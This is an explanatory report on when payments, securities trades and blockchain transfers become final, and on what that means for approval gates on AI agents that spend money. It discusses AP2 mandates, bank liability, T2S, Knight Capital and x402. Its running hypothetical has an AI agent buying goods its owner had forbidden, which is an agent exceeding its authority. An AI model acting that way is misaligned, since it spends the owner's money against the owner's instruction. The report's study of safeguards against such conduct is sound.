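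A developer who relaxes the gate for card payments because they are "reversible for 120 days" is therefore relying on a protection that covers payments made by a thief and probably not those made by the agent. But a card still protects the owner if the agent picks a dishonest merchant, whereas an instant transfer would not.

### What a signed mandate proves

Luitel points out that every company's record of the forbidden shirt purchase may be accurate. The retailer has an order from the owner's account, the payment service has a charge, and the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy. The owner may have approved the agent's access to the shop weeks earlier, and that access still works at checkout. Only the provider can see that this task excluded buying, and it may be reluctant to produce evidence against itself.

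Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops authentication standards. The protocol uses mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a user allowed. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two types. A checkout mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy particular goods. A payment mandate shows the payment companies that the agent may pay for them. The payment mandate includes a code computed from the contents of the basket, so an agent cannot use approval for one basket to pay for another.

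If the user is present, the merchant first signs the final basket. The agent then passes it to a "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary software with no language model. The user sees the goods and the payment method there and approves them, for example with a fingerprint. The trusted surface then signs both mandates. This improves on a prompt that the agent writes itself, because it prevents the agent from misdescribing the purchase when the user approves it.

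The user can also approve a purchase in advance. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of buying a pair of shoes when the price drops below 100 dollars. The agent must repeat the task back to the user, who signs "open" mandates that list the conditions. Later, the agent uses its own key to sign "closed" mandates for a specific basket, and the merchant and the payment companies check that basket against the user's conditions. The agent may not use an open mandate for a second basket unless it has received a rejection for the first. AP2 also recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows.

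In this mode, the user confirms when giving the instruction, perhaps weeks before the payment. But a merchant that is unsure whether it can meet the request can require the user to return and confirm the purchase. Any party, including the bank that issued the card, can also require an existing check such as 3-D Secure, in which the cardholder confirms an online payment, often in a banking app.

AP2 would probably have stopped the purchase of the forbidden shirt if the retailer had used it. The owner had signed no mandate to buy anything, so the retailer's software should have refused the order, whatever the agent had concluded about its task. AP2 would have stopped the purchase of the large shirt only if "medium" was one of the signed conditions. The conditions can also limit which payment methods the agent uses, so an owner could let it buy by credit card but not by bank transfer.

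The signature is sometimes weaker evidence of the user's consent than it seems. AP2 lets a merchant trust a list of agent providers and accept mandates signed with the provider's key instead of the user's. Such a mandate proves only that the provider vouches for the user's consent, and the provider has a stake in any dispute over whether the agent ignored its instructions.

A genuine mandate can also weaken the owner's position in a dispute. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a shopping standard that works with AP2, describes the checkout mandate as protecting the business and the payment mandate as protecting funds. Merchants are meant to use AP2's checkout mandate as evidence in disputes, and a retailer with a valid one for a large shirt is in a stronger position than one with only an order number. AP2 leaves dispute resolution to others and offers the mandates as "supporting evidence"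 for whatever liability rules the payment networks adopt.

Its first version supports cards and similar payments that the merchant pulls. Support for real-time bank transfers such as Pix is planned. A mandate would document those transfers just as well, but they have no chargeback process where it could be used.

### The argument over who pays

In the autumn of 2026, American banks tried to avoid bearing losses from AI agents' payments, and often to keep the agents out. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Citi does not let outside agents log in to customers' accounts or make transactions on its platforms, though some services can still read account data. JPMorgan Chase said it would block outside agents until its own protective tools were ready. Bank of America is limiting access while it works out who is liable for payments that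 an AI authorises, and wants a person to approve money leaving an account.

Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) tells customers that, from 24 November, the bank may treat requests through an outside AI tool as if they came directly from the customer. It also reserves the right to block such tools. The bank's *Online Access Agreement* (2026), in force from May, already treats a human delegate's transactions as the customer's own, "including those you did not want or intend", unless the law prohibits it. Collins (2026), in *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*, reports that other large banks have also told customers that they are on their own if an agent makes a mistake or attackers take it over.

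The banks have a reasonable practical complaint. Two industry leaders quoted in *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (Pape, 2026) said that banks had not built their fraud and identity controls for software that acts as the customer. The banks also have a commercial motive. Albu cites an estimate by Apollo's chief economist that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold 1.6 trillion dollars in deposits that pay no interest. If agents moved that money to better accounts, or forced the banks to match a 3% rate, it could cost the banks up to 47 billion dollars a year.

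The Electronic Fund Transfer Act does not let consumers sign away the rights it gives them, so the banks' new terms cannot turn a real theft into an authorised payment. The terms matter most where the statute is unclear, such as when an attacker hijacks an agent that the customer installed. Albu reports that regulators privately welcomed the banks' restrictions and think the law may need clarifying. But *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks' Agentic AI Policies* (PYMNTS, 2026) says regulators are reportedly examining whether the liability terms treat customers unfairly. Kaitlin Asrow, New York's acting financial superintendent, wants long-standing consumer protections to survive the spread of AI, according to *New York's top financial regulator zeroing in on agentic commerce* (Pizzolato, 2026).

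The card networks are more welcoming, since they earn money when agents shop. Mastercard's Sherri Haymond said that an agent's purchase should strengthen the trust built into payments. Fortune (2026) reports that Visa expects to send most purchases to the user for approval at first. But when Visa and OpenAI announced that agents in ChatGPT would be able to pay Visa merchants, they did not specify who bears the loss if an agent buys the wrong thing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay*.

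Lawyers agree at least that the software cannot pay. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can't Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) describes an analysis by the law firm Gamma Law, which argues that responsibility must fall on a user, developer, platform or some other legal person. A New York enforcement attorney on the Clearing House panel would hold AI providers responsible when their software exceeds its instructions. Attorneys quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect lawsuits to test how far existing consumer law reaches.

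Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, suggests deciding in advance who bears the loss, for example by assigning it to whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply. The card industry set a precedent when it made the party that had not adopted chip technology pay for certain counterfeit fraud. Under this test, the agent's provider would bear the loss for the forbidden shirt, because it was the only company that knew about the instruction. For the wrong size, the answer depends on whether the owner ever mentioned medium. The rule would also affect how often agents pause, because a provider that has to pay for unwanted purchases has a reason to make its agent ask, while one that can leave the loss with the customer has more reason to keep the checkout fast.

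Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced in July 2026, addresses evidence rather than losses. It would generally require agents with formally delegated authority to keep real-time records of what they do for users. It would also direct NIST, the federal standards institute, to identify or develop standards for verifying that authority. Luitel objects that the bill does not expressly require a chain of evidence linking the user's instruction to the retailer's and the payment service's records.

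### What agent wallets do before they pay

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) announced a wallet, initially for US Pro subscribers, that for now requires a security check for every purchase. According to Pogorelec's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026), the user reviews the items, total and chosen card, then approves the purchase with a face scan, fingerprint or similar check. The card network issues a substitute card number for the agent to use only after this approval.

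The user keeps the card's protection for eligible disputes, such as a defective item, and the approval creates a record of what the user authorised, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026). That record makes it harder for an agent to buy a forbidden shirt, and harder for a user who tapped "approve" too quickly to dispute the large one. Pogorelec's list of what the user reviews does not include the merchant's refund terms. For a nonrefundable flight, those terms would matter more than the choice of card.

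A different kind of wallet limits a mistaken agent's spending to the money the user has loaded. PayBox, which the crypto-payments company MoonPay launched in July 2026, lets Claude and ChatGPT users load a balance from a bank account or with cryptocurrency. They can then tell the agent in plain English to buy something from any merchant that accepts agents, Fortune (2026) reports. However, because the user authorised the transfer that loaded the wallet, the right to dispute a bank transfer may not help with the agent's later purchases.

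Agents may not always need approval for every purchase. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reports that OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time. Wagman thinks they should, because an agent that needs approval for every purchase is only a faster checkout button, and he proposes conditions such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". Visa's Jack Forestell imagines an agent offering to stop checking once a user has approved a thousand purchases. A thousand good purchases are evidence that the agent can shop, but if they were all shirts that the owner could have returned, they are little help in deciding whether to let it book a flight.

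## Securities trades: cancellable, binding and final at different moments

A share purchase on an exchange binds the buyer within a fraction of a second, but the shares and the money usually change hands a day or two later. If an AI agent makes a mistaken trade, its owner normally loses the right to cancel when the trade executes, and bears any change in the share price from then on. A gate's designer who looked only at settlement finality might wrongly conclude that the owner has a day or two to cancel. The owner can still sell the shares to someone else, a remedy that the sender of a mistaken wire lacks.

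### From order to settlement

Suppose an owner asks an agent to buy 100 shares at about 50 euros each, and the agent orders 1,000. The agent sends the order to a broker, which passes it to an exchange. If the order sets a maximum price that no seller will accept yet, it waits on the exchange, and the owner can cancel it through the broker until it trades. If the agent orders at the market price, the exchange fills the order almost at once from offers already waiting, and a request to cancel will arrive too late.

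Execution creates a contract that obliges the owner to pay 50,000 euros instead of 5,000, and the owner cannot cancel it without the seller's consent. Getting that consent is rarely practical, because the two sides of an exchange trade usually do not know each other's identity. Refusing to pay would not help either, since the broker could sell the shares and charge the owner for any loss.

In clearing, a central counterparty usually becomes the seller to every buyer and the buyer to every seller, so that neither side depends on the other's solvency. It also nets each member's trades in the same share. If the broker's other customers sold 1,000 of these shares on the same day, the broker may have nothing to settle. The agent's purchase has no separate settlement, so a gate that waited for one would wait indefinitely.

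Whatever remains after netting goes to a central securities depository, which records who holds which securities. The depository compares the two sides' settlement instructions and then moves the shares and the money together.

| Stage | What happens | Who can cancel |
|---|---|---|
| Order waiting | The exchange holds the order until a seller accepts the price | The owner, through the broker |
| Trade executed | Buyer and seller are bound | The exchange, in exceptional cases |
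| Settlement instructions sent | The depository compares the two sides' details | Either side can withdraw its instruction, but the trade still binds it |
| Instructions matched | The details agree | Both sides together |
| Settled | Shares and money have moved | Nobody, though a new trade or transfer can reverse the effect |

The owner's practical remedy is to sell the 900 surplus shares, which is a form of compensation. If the gap between the buying and selling price is two cents, this costs 18 euros plus commission. If the price has also fallen by 2% before the owner notices, it costs another 900 euros. If the price has risen, the owner can make money. The cost depends on how easily the share trades and how soon the owner notices the mistake, and settlement has little effect on either. Selling 900 shares in a large company takes seconds, but in a company that few people trade it could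 take days and push the price down.

### Cancelling and holding instructions in T2S

Many European depositories settle trades on TARGET2-Securities (T2S), a platform run by the euro area's central banks. The ECB's *T2S User Requirements* (2024) sets out when users can withdraw an instruction.

Before T2S settles a trade, it normally checks that the buyer's and the seller's instructions match. They must agree on the security, the quantity, the trade date, the intended settlement date and the parties, among other details. If the amounts of money differ by up to 2 euros on a trade of 100,000 euros or less, or up to 25 euros on a larger one, the instructions can still match, and T2S uses the seller's figure.

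Matching would not catch the agent's mistake, because the buyer's and seller's instructions both correctly record a trade of 1,000 shares. Only the owner's original request for 100 shares would reveal the error, and the depository never receives that request.

Before matching, either participant can cancel its own instruction. After matching, both must send a cancellation. If only one does, T2S notifies the other side and keeps the request pending. If the trade settles before the other side does so, the request fails and T2S notifies its sender. If settlement fails on the due date, perhaps because the seller does not have the shares, T2S carries out any cancellation that both sides have requested before it tries to settle the trade again.

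Some instructions enter T2S already matched, for example after a depository has compared them itself, so there may be no stage at which one side can cancel alone. The participants are banks and brokers, so the agent's owner can only ask the broker to cancel. Cancelling an instruction leaves the contract in place, which makes it much more useful for correcting errors in how a trade was recorded than for getting out of a bad trade. A buyer who cancels an instruction will normally have to send a corrected version. Participants can change processing details such as an instruction's priority, but an error in the quantity requires a new instruction.

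T2S also cancels instructions that have not settled. It cancels unmatched ones after 20 working days and matched ones after 60, counting from the intended settlement date or the last change in status, whichever is later. Most trades settle long before then. A model searching the document for deadlines could easily mistake these limits for recall windows.

The hold is the closest equivalent in T2S to a confirmation gate. A participant can put an instruction on hold, let it match, and release it for settlement later. Only the party that placed a hold can lift it, so if the participant and its depository have both placed one, both must release the instruction. A hold can last beyond the intended settlement date, but T2S then treats the instruction as having failed, and EU rules impose a cash penalty for late settlement.

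A broker could use holds to make every trade by an agent wait for a person's approval. But with the mistaken purchase, the person would be approving the delivery of 1,000 shares the owner had already bought. Declining would save no money and would add a penalty.

A hold is far more useful when an agent moves securities without selling them, for example to an account at another broker. There is no earlier trade, so the mistake is the delivery itself, and a pause just before settlement can still prevent it. Matching, a safeguard that bank transfers to strangers lack, also gives some protection because the receiving side normally has to send its own instruction. A stranger's bank that was not expecting any shares would not send one, so the transfer would not settle.

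T2S can also make a delivery depend on a condition outside the platform. It blocks the securities until an "administering party", a third party that both sides rely on, confirms that the condition has been met. If the condition fails, the administering party can cancel the instruction alone. Once T2S has blocked the securities, the buyer and seller cannot cancel without the administering party, even if they both agree.

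### Entry, irrevocability and finality

European finality law attaches consequences to three moments in the processing of a transfer order. In T2S, an order enters the system when the platform has validated it, becomes irrevocable when it matches, and becomes final when T2S has debited and credited the accounts.

If a participant becomes insolvent, the protection its order receives depends on when the order entered the system. Suppose a court opens insolvency proceedings against a broker at eleven. A broker's order that entered the system at ten still binds the broker's administrator. One that enters at half past eleven binds the administrator only if the system carries it out on the same business day and the operator can prove that it neither knew nor should have known about the insolvency. These rules come from the Settlement Finality Directive of 1998, and the European Commission's *Regulation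 of the European Parliament and of the Council on settlement finality* (2025), a proposal to replace the Directive, keeps them.

In T2S, the buyer and seller can still cancel a matched instruction together even when it is "irrevocable". An agent that saw "irrevocable" in a status field before settlement would be wrong to tell its owner that nothing could be done.

As with Citibank's wires, finality does not determine who is entitled to keep the securities. The Commission's proposal expressly preserves claims for recovery or restitution, including in cases of fraud or technical error, as long as they do not revoke the order or undo the netting. A seller that delivered the same shares twice could therefore still sue to get the second lot back.

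All three moments come after execution. By the time the purchase of 1,000 shares enters T2S, the owner has been bound to it for hours, perhaps since the day before. The law does not address that earlier exposure because it is designed to deal with a participant's failure.

### The proposal to replace the Directive

In 2023, the Commission concluded that the Directive worked well and needed no major overhaul. By December 2025, it was proposing to replace the Directive with a regulation, which would apply directly in every member state. Its main complaint was that national governments had transposed the Directive differently. For example, they disagree on exactly when an order becomes irrevocable and protected from insolvency, which causes trouble when a trade passes through systems in two countries.

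Under the regulation, each system would still set these moments in its own rules, following common principles, so a developer could not write a single European finality point into a gate. The Commission considered imposing uniform moments on every type of system but decided that this would make some systems less efficient. EU regulators could add technical standards, including for distributed ledgers, where finality can be probabilistic.

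Under one provision, if a member state registered a system from outside the EU, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) would have to publish that system's finality moments in a standardised format. An agent could consult such a list more easily than a rulebook of several hundred pages. The list would still describe only the rights of banks and brokers, not those of their customers.

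The proposal was still under negotiation in autumn 2026. The Parliament's economic committee had published a draft report on it by June, according to the law firm CMS's notice *European Parliament* (2026). MLex's *EU settlement-finality overhaul amendments unveiled by European Parliament* (2026) reported in August that lawmakers' amendments were public. On 9 October, finance ministers agreed the key elements of their position on the wider package of market reforms that includes the regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets financial overhaul to unify markets and reshape savings into investment* (2026). The Council still had to adopt that position formally, and the Parliament had yet to agree its own.

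In a July note, the Council of the EU (2026) gave the end of the year as the target for agreement. By October, that looked ambitious. Even a quick agreement would change little at first, because existing systems would have five years to obtain a new designation, according to the law firm Clifford Chance.

### Cancelling a clearly erroneous trade

Exchanges can cancel a trade after execution, but do so mainly when the price was absurd. EU law requires them to be able to cancel, change or correct trades in exceptional cases. American exchanges have more detailed rules for "clearly erroneous" trades, which they tightened after the flash crash of May 2010, when some shares briefly traded for a cent.

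The broker must normally ask the exchange for a review within 30 minutes of the trade. Exchange officials then compare the trade's price with a reference price, usually the price of the last trade before it. In regular trading hours, the difference must be at least 10% for shares priced up to $25, 5% for shares up to $50, and 3% for more expensive ones. Outside those hours, the thresholds double.

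If a share last traded at 40 dollars and an agent buys it at 43 dollars in regular hours, the price is 7.5% too high and exceeds the 5% threshold. But if the agent buys 1,000 shares instead of 100 at 40 dollars, or buys the wrong company's shares at their market price, the trade stands because the price is normal, however obvious the mistake is to the owner. An owner who notices after an hour has missed the deadline, whatever the price.

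The rules now help even less than these figures suggest. Since 2013, American exchanges have phased in price bands that prevent most trades far from the recent average, typically more than 5% away for large companies and 10% for many smaller ones. In 2022, the exchanges stopped reviewing most regular-hours trades in shares covered by the bands. The exceptions include trades that a technical fault lets through outside the bands. The 43-dollar purchase would therefore probably be prevented, or would stand if the band was wide enough to allow it. The percentage thresholds matter mostly before the market opens and after it closes.

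Other traders have good reason to want narrow cancellation rules. Someone who sold shares to the agent may have used the proceeds to buy something else, and cancelling the first trade would leave them with a position they hadn't planned. Payment finality protects recipients for the same reason, but for securities trades the protection starts at execution.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

The costliest test of these rules came when a program at Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of American shares, kept trading after it should have stopped. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the incident in an October 2013 order against the firm.

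Knight had written new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that began on 1 August 2012. Its order router ran on eight servers, but a technician copied the code to only seven, and nobody checked the work. The new code reused a flag that had once switched on an old function called Power Peg, still present on the eighth server. When customers' orders with that flag reached that server, Power Peg repeatedly sent orders to the market without registering that the market had already filled them.

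In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million executions, covering over 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 stocks and had sold short about $3.15 billion of shares in the other 74. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only the six stocks whose prices had moved at least 30% from the day's opening. The threshold was that high because an accident affecting 20 or more stocks fell under a separate rule that made trades harder to cancel. The SEC found that prices moved by more than 10% in 37 of the stocks Knight was trading heavily, so more of the trades might have qualified for cancellation under the ordinary thresholds.

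The loss was about 7% of the combined value of the positions, which also shows why price thresholds are a poor safeguard. Moderate price changes on an enormous volume of shares ruined Knight, and most of its trades took place at prices that no exchange would have called clearly erroneous.

At the time, American trades settled three business days after execution, so Wednesday's trades were due to settle on Monday 6 August. By then Knight had sold most of its unwanted positions, and that day it announced a $400 million rescue by a group of investors. An approval gate at settlement would have come after the firm had lost the money and found new owners. Blocking settlement then would only have added unpaid debts to the loss.

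Pausing each order for human approval might not have worked either, because the executions averaged about 100 shares, an ordinary size, and nobody could have read 4 million prompts. Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not generally read them.

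The SEC criticized Knight for having no adequate automatic check at the last point before orders left for the market. Such a check could have compared outgoing orders with incoming customer orders. Knight had also set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions built up, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop trading. An SEC rule adopted in 2010 already required brokers to block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, and Knight paid a $12 million penalty for breaking it. A trading agent could have a similar limit on its total position, which would stop further orders until a person had looked. At Knight, such a limit would have interrupted staff once, within the first minutes.

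### Less time before settlement

The United States moved from two-day to one-day settlement on 28 May 2024. *EU move to next-day securities settlement puts pressure on post-trade operations* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the European Union will follow on 11 October 2027, and that changes to how firms confirm and allocate trades will begin earlier. ESMA is asking firms to test their systems and check that the banks and brokers they depend on are ready.

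The main benefit of a shorter settlement cycle is that buyers and sellers spend less time exposed to each other's default. It would not have helped or hurt Knight, because the firm's exposure began at execution, and it would not change the 30-minute deadline for clearly erroneous trades.

One-day settlement gives investors less time than two-day settlement to correct the details of a trade before it settles. Suppose an agent at an investment firm buys 10,000 shares for several clients and assigns 2,000 of them to the wrong client's account. The purchase was correct, so nobody needs to cancel it. Under two-day settlement, an employee who spotted the error the next morning could often correct the instructions before the shares moved. Under one-day settlement, the shares may already be in the wrong account by then, and the firm has to arrange a second transfer and perhaps compensate a client.

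American rules now require brokers to arrange for the parties to allocate and confirm institutional trades by the end of the trade date. The US depository's usual deadline for the final approval is 9 p.m. in New York, which is normally 3 a.m. in Frankfurt. A European firm whose agent trades American shares must therefore either have someone awake to correct the agent's mistakes or check the allocation before the agent submits it.

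Trades within Europe will have the same problem after October 2027. T2S settles many trades overnight, so if an agent sends a trade to the wrong account on Monday afternoon, the shares could be there before the agent's owner starts work on Tuesday.

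## Blockchain transfers: finality as a probability

A blockchain is a ledger that many independent computers share, and no operator decides when a payment on it is final. The computers group payments into blocks and link each block to the one before. Each block added after a payment makes it less likely to be reversed. These probabilities are easy to misread when designing a confirmation gate. They describe how well a recipient is protected against a payer who cheats, but they don't give an owner a way to recover money that an agent sent to the wrong person.

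### Nakamoto's calculation

On Bitcoin, computers called miners compete to add the next block by solving a puzzle through trial and error, which takes the network about ten minutes on average. Miners treat the longest chain as the true one. A dishonest customer can therefore pay a supplier and secretly mine a second chain in which the same coins go back to the customer. If the secret chain becomes longer than the public one, the payment disappears, perhaps after the supplier has shipped the goods.

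Satoshi Nakamoto calculated this attack's chance of success in *Bitcoin* (2008), the paper that introduced the currency. If q is the attacker's share of the computing power and p is everyone else's, an attacker who is z blocks behind eventually catches up with probability (q/p)^z. An attacker with 10% of the power has a one in nine chance of catching up from one block behind and about a two in a million chance from six.

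The attacker also mines while the supplier waits, however, and may be fewer than z blocks behind by the end. Nakamoto models the number of blocks the attacker has found, k, as a Poisson variable (a standard model for counting random events) with mean λ = zq/p. The chance of success is then the sum over every k of

(λ^k × e^−λ / k!) × (q/p)^(z−k),

where the last factor becomes 1 once k reaches z. For z = 1, λ is 1/9. The attacker has found nothing with probability 0.8948 and then catches up one time in nine, which contributes 0.0994. With probability 0.1052, the attacker has found at least one block and has already caught up. The total is 0.2046, or about 20%.

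| Blocks added after the payment | Nakamoto's figure for a 10% attacker | Corrected figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.5% | 20.0% |
| 2 | 5.1% | 5.6% |
| 6 | 0.02% | 0.06% |
| 10 | 0.0001% | 0.0008% |

*Double Spend Races* (Grunspan and Pérez-Marco, 2017) corrects Nakamoto's risk figures. Nakamoto assumed that honest miners find their blocks in exactly the average time. Sometimes they are slower, which gives the attacker more time, so the true risk after six blocks is almost two and a half times the figure Nakamoto published. A supplier who sees six blocks take two hours instead of the usual one has reason to wait for more blocks.

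The result depends even more on the assumed attacker. If the attacker has 30% of the computing power, a 6.5% risk remains after ten blocks, and the supplier must wait for 32 blocks, or more than five hours, to bring it below 0.1%. A rule such as "final after six blocks" therefore depends on a guess about how powerful an attacker might be, which a legal finality point does not.

### Ethereum's finality

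Ethereum, the largest blockchain for programmable contracts, has an explicit finality point. Validators produce its blocks and lock up ether, the network's currency, as a deposit. Ben Edgington, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, explains the timing in a 2026 post. Validators have a 12-second slot for each block and vote in rounds of 32 slots. A block becomes final after two rounds in which validators holding at least two-thirds of the deposits agree. That takes at least 2 × 32 × 12 = 768 seconds, or nearly 13 minutes. The average transaction also waits half a round for the voting to start, so it takes 16 minutes in total.

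Attackers who control less than a third of the deposits cannot reverse a final block. Attackers who control more might finalise two conflicting histories, but they would forfeit at least a third of all deposited ether, almost 13 million ether when Edgington wrote. A block has no such guarantee until it is final. With a newer "fast confirmation" rule, users can learn in about 13 seconds that a block will probably stand, but the rule depends on a healthy network and falls back to full finality when there is trouble.

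Ethereum's developers hope to cut the wait for finality to about ten seconds in stages, and the first could come in 2027. *Upgrading Finality 2* (Edgington, 2026) reports how quickly 19 people and organisations said they needed finality. Services that move tokens between blockchains often wanted it in 10 to 20 seconds, while shop payments need confirmation in one to three. Some institutions were content with minutes because they are used to settlement taking days.

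### Who should wait

Most of these users rely on incoming payments. Suppose an agent sells a dataset for 5,000 USDC. If it releases the data after one block and the payment disappears, it has lost the data, so it should wait for finality, or at least long enough to make the risk small relative to the price. Crypto exchanges make the same trade-off by waiting for a set number of blocks before they credit a deposit. Circle, which issues USDC, offers both choices for moving the token between blockchains. The standard route waits about 15 minutes for Ethereum's finality. The fast route takes about 20 seconds, but Circle charges a fee and limits the total amount in transit.

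If the agent instead pays 5,000 USDC to the wrong address, waiting does not help its owner recover the money. The 20% in Nakamoto's table is the chance that a payer with a tenth of Bitcoin's computing power could steal the money back. An ordinary owner has almost none of that power, so the figure is not the owner's chance of recalling the payment. A model would therefore be wrong to treat "not yet final" as "still reversible".

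Until a transaction enters a block, the wallet can often publish a competing one with a higher fee, which may replace it. On Ethereum this window usually lasts a few seconds, too short for a person to notice a mistake. A gate for outgoing payments therefore has to come before the agent signs, because anyone who holds the signed transaction can publish it.

### What can bring the money back

Nakamoto wrote that irreversible transfers would protect sellers and that escrow could protect buyers. Escrow is one of several ways to recover money after a final transfer, most of which depend on someone other than the owner.

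| Way back | Who controls it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary return | The recipient | A way to reach the recipient |
| Freeze of a stablecoin | The company that issued the token | A reason the issuer accepts, such as a court order |
| Escrow contract | Whoever the contract allows to release or refund the money | The agent must have paid through it |
| Time-lock contract | Usually the owner or a second key-holder | The owner must have set it up beforehand |
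| Chargeback on a stablecoin debit card | The card network and the banks | A ground in the network's rules |

The recipient is harder to reach than with a bank transfer, because a blockchain address has no name attached and no bank can forward a request. Fedwire normally returns a wire sent to a nonexistent account, but tokens sent to an address nobody has the key to stay there permanently.

USDC is a stablecoin, a token that its issuer promises to redeem at a fixed value. Its issuer, Circle, can block an address from sending or receiving USDC, even long after a payment is final on the blockchain. This freezes the tokens in place but doesn't return them. Tether, which issues the largest stablecoin, can also destroy frozen tokens and issue replacements to the victim. Both companies use these powers mainly for sanctions, court orders and crime, so an owner who made an honest mistake and has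 no court order has little basis for asking them to act. A recipient who expects a freeze can also swap USDC for ether, which has no issuer to freeze it.

Fortytwo, an AI network, runs an escrow contract that refunds the payer if the operator has not released the money by a deadline. The administrator can set that deadline between five minutes and 24 hours for new payments. Anyone may trigger the refund after the deadline, but the money can only go to the original payer. This protects an agent whose supplier never delivers, but it would not protect one that ordered the wrong service, because the supplier would deliver and collect the money. Eco, a stablecoin payments company, also lists Circle's Refund Protocol, which manages an escrow period and disputes for merchants, and stablecoin-funded debit cards, whose chargeback rights come from the card network.

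A time-lock contract publishes a withdrawal some hours before carrying it out. Waiting does help the owner here, because during those hours the tokens have not left and the owner can cancel without anyone's consent.

In principle, a blockchain's users can also agree to change the ledger. Most of Ethereum's users did so in 2016, after a thief took more than $50 million from an investment fund called The DAO, but they will not do it to reverse a misdirected invoice payment.

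### How agents pay with x402

Software agents make most of their blockchain payments in stablecoins, often through x402, an open protocol that the crypto exchange Coinbase developed and contributed to a foundation under the Linux Foundation. For example, an agent requests a data file from a server, which replies with a price. The agent signs an authorisation that fixes the amount, recipient, network and expiry date, then repeats the request with the authorisation attached. A company acting as a facilitator checks the signature and submits the transfer, and the server sends the file.

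Coinbase's facilitator aims to settle 95% of payments on Base within 0.9 seconds. Base is a network that Coinbase built on top of Ethereum, and "settled" means that Base has accepted the transfer, not that Ethereum has made it final. Sellers can accept the difference when a file costs a cent. Coinbase describes the two main kinds of payment, at a fixed price or at a variable price up to a ceiling, as irreversible for the buyer once settled. There are no chargebacks, and a refund is a new transfer that the seller chooses to make.

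These payments are numerous and tiny. Visa counts about $15 million across 109.6 million transactions since the protocol's launch in May 2025, an average of 14 cents. CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* reports that monthly volume fell from $5.15 million in November 2025 to $1.19 million in May 2026, spread over 2.89 million payments. According to OpenZeppelin (2026), a blockchain security company, 98.6% of agents' transactions used USDC, and the median was between 1 and 10 cents. The research firm Four Pillars reports that 90% of transactions were once fraudulent, though that share has since dropped below 10%, so the early counts are a poor measure of real demand.

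A gate that stopped every irreversible action would stop every one of these payments. Ten seconds of attention from someone who earns 30 dollars an hour costs about 8 cents, more than many of the payments are worth. The gate also can't use the time of finality to choose which payments to ask about, because a one-cent payment and a 5,000-dollar one settle in the same way. Coinbase's buyer software instead lets the owner cap each payment and the total over a period, and restrict which recipients the agent may pay.

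Settlement status does matter to a paying agent deciding whether to retry. If the network is slow, the facilitator may return "settlement_pending", which means it has sent the transfer but has no confirmation yet. An agent that takes this for a failure and signs a new payment may pay twice. Resending the original authorisation is safe, because the token's contract accepts it only once. Coinbase's spending limits keep counting a payment whose outcome is unclear, so the agent may end up spending less than its limit, but not more.

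### Lobstar Wilde

In February 2026, an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde gave away tokens worth several hundred thousand dollars when it meant to send about $300 worth. Its developer, Nik Pash, who writes as pashpashpash, described the incident in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. Pash had given the agent an X account and a wallet containing $50,000. Strangers created a cryptocurrency in the agent's name and gave the agent 5% of the supply, about 52 million tokens. The agent began regularly buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the tokens and sending them to people who begged for money in its replies.

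Then the agent's session crashed because a tool call's name exceeded a 200-character limit. Pash started a new session and told the agent to catch up by reading its old conversations. It recovered the habit but did not learn that it already owned 52 million tokens. When a user asked for 4 SOL, about 320 dollars, to treat an uncle's tetanus, the agent bought roughly 300 dollars' worth of tokens and only then checked its balance. It mistook the entire balance for the new purchase and sent all of it.

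Pash values the gift at about $450,000. ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, puts it at about $250,000 at the time of the transfer and $440,000 after the price rose. These figures probably exceed what the recipient could have raised, because selling 5% of a small currency's supply pushes its price down. ForkLog also reports an X user's theory that the agent misplaced a decimal point and meant to send 52,439 tokens. Pash's explanation is better supported, since he had access to the agent's records.

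The transfer took place on Solana, which reaches finality in roughly 12.8 seconds according to the staking company Everstake. A slower blockchain would not have helped, because Pash had no right to cancel the transfer. The wallet recovered to more than $300,000 by the end of the day, but the money came from fees on the trading that the publicity attracted.

The agent's earlier gifts were just as final as this one, so a gate based on finality would have interrupted all of them. By the time the large one arrived, Pash might well have been approving them by reflex. A cap of 1,000 dollars per transfer would have stopped only the mistake, if ordinary software calculated the value from the transaction itself. Asking the agent whether the payment was large would have failed, because it believed it was sending 300 dollars.

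### Proposals for a machine-readable settlement state

In 2026, several people published Internet-Drafts proposing standard records that would show an agent a payment's status. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises internet protocols. These drafts are individual proposals, not standards, and each lapses after six months unless its author renews it.

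*Categorical Settlement Attestation Format for Agentic-Payment Flows* (Hopley, 2026) addresses finality most directly, defining three payment states. "SETTLED" means the payment is final enough for the operator that issues the record. "PENDING_FINALITY" means the payment is in a block but the operator is still waiting for more blocks. "REVERSED" means a payment the operator once called settled no longer counts, for example because the blockchain dropped the block or the operator reversed a fraud. In June, the draft's IETF page showed no intended status as a published standard, and this version expired on 1 December 2026.

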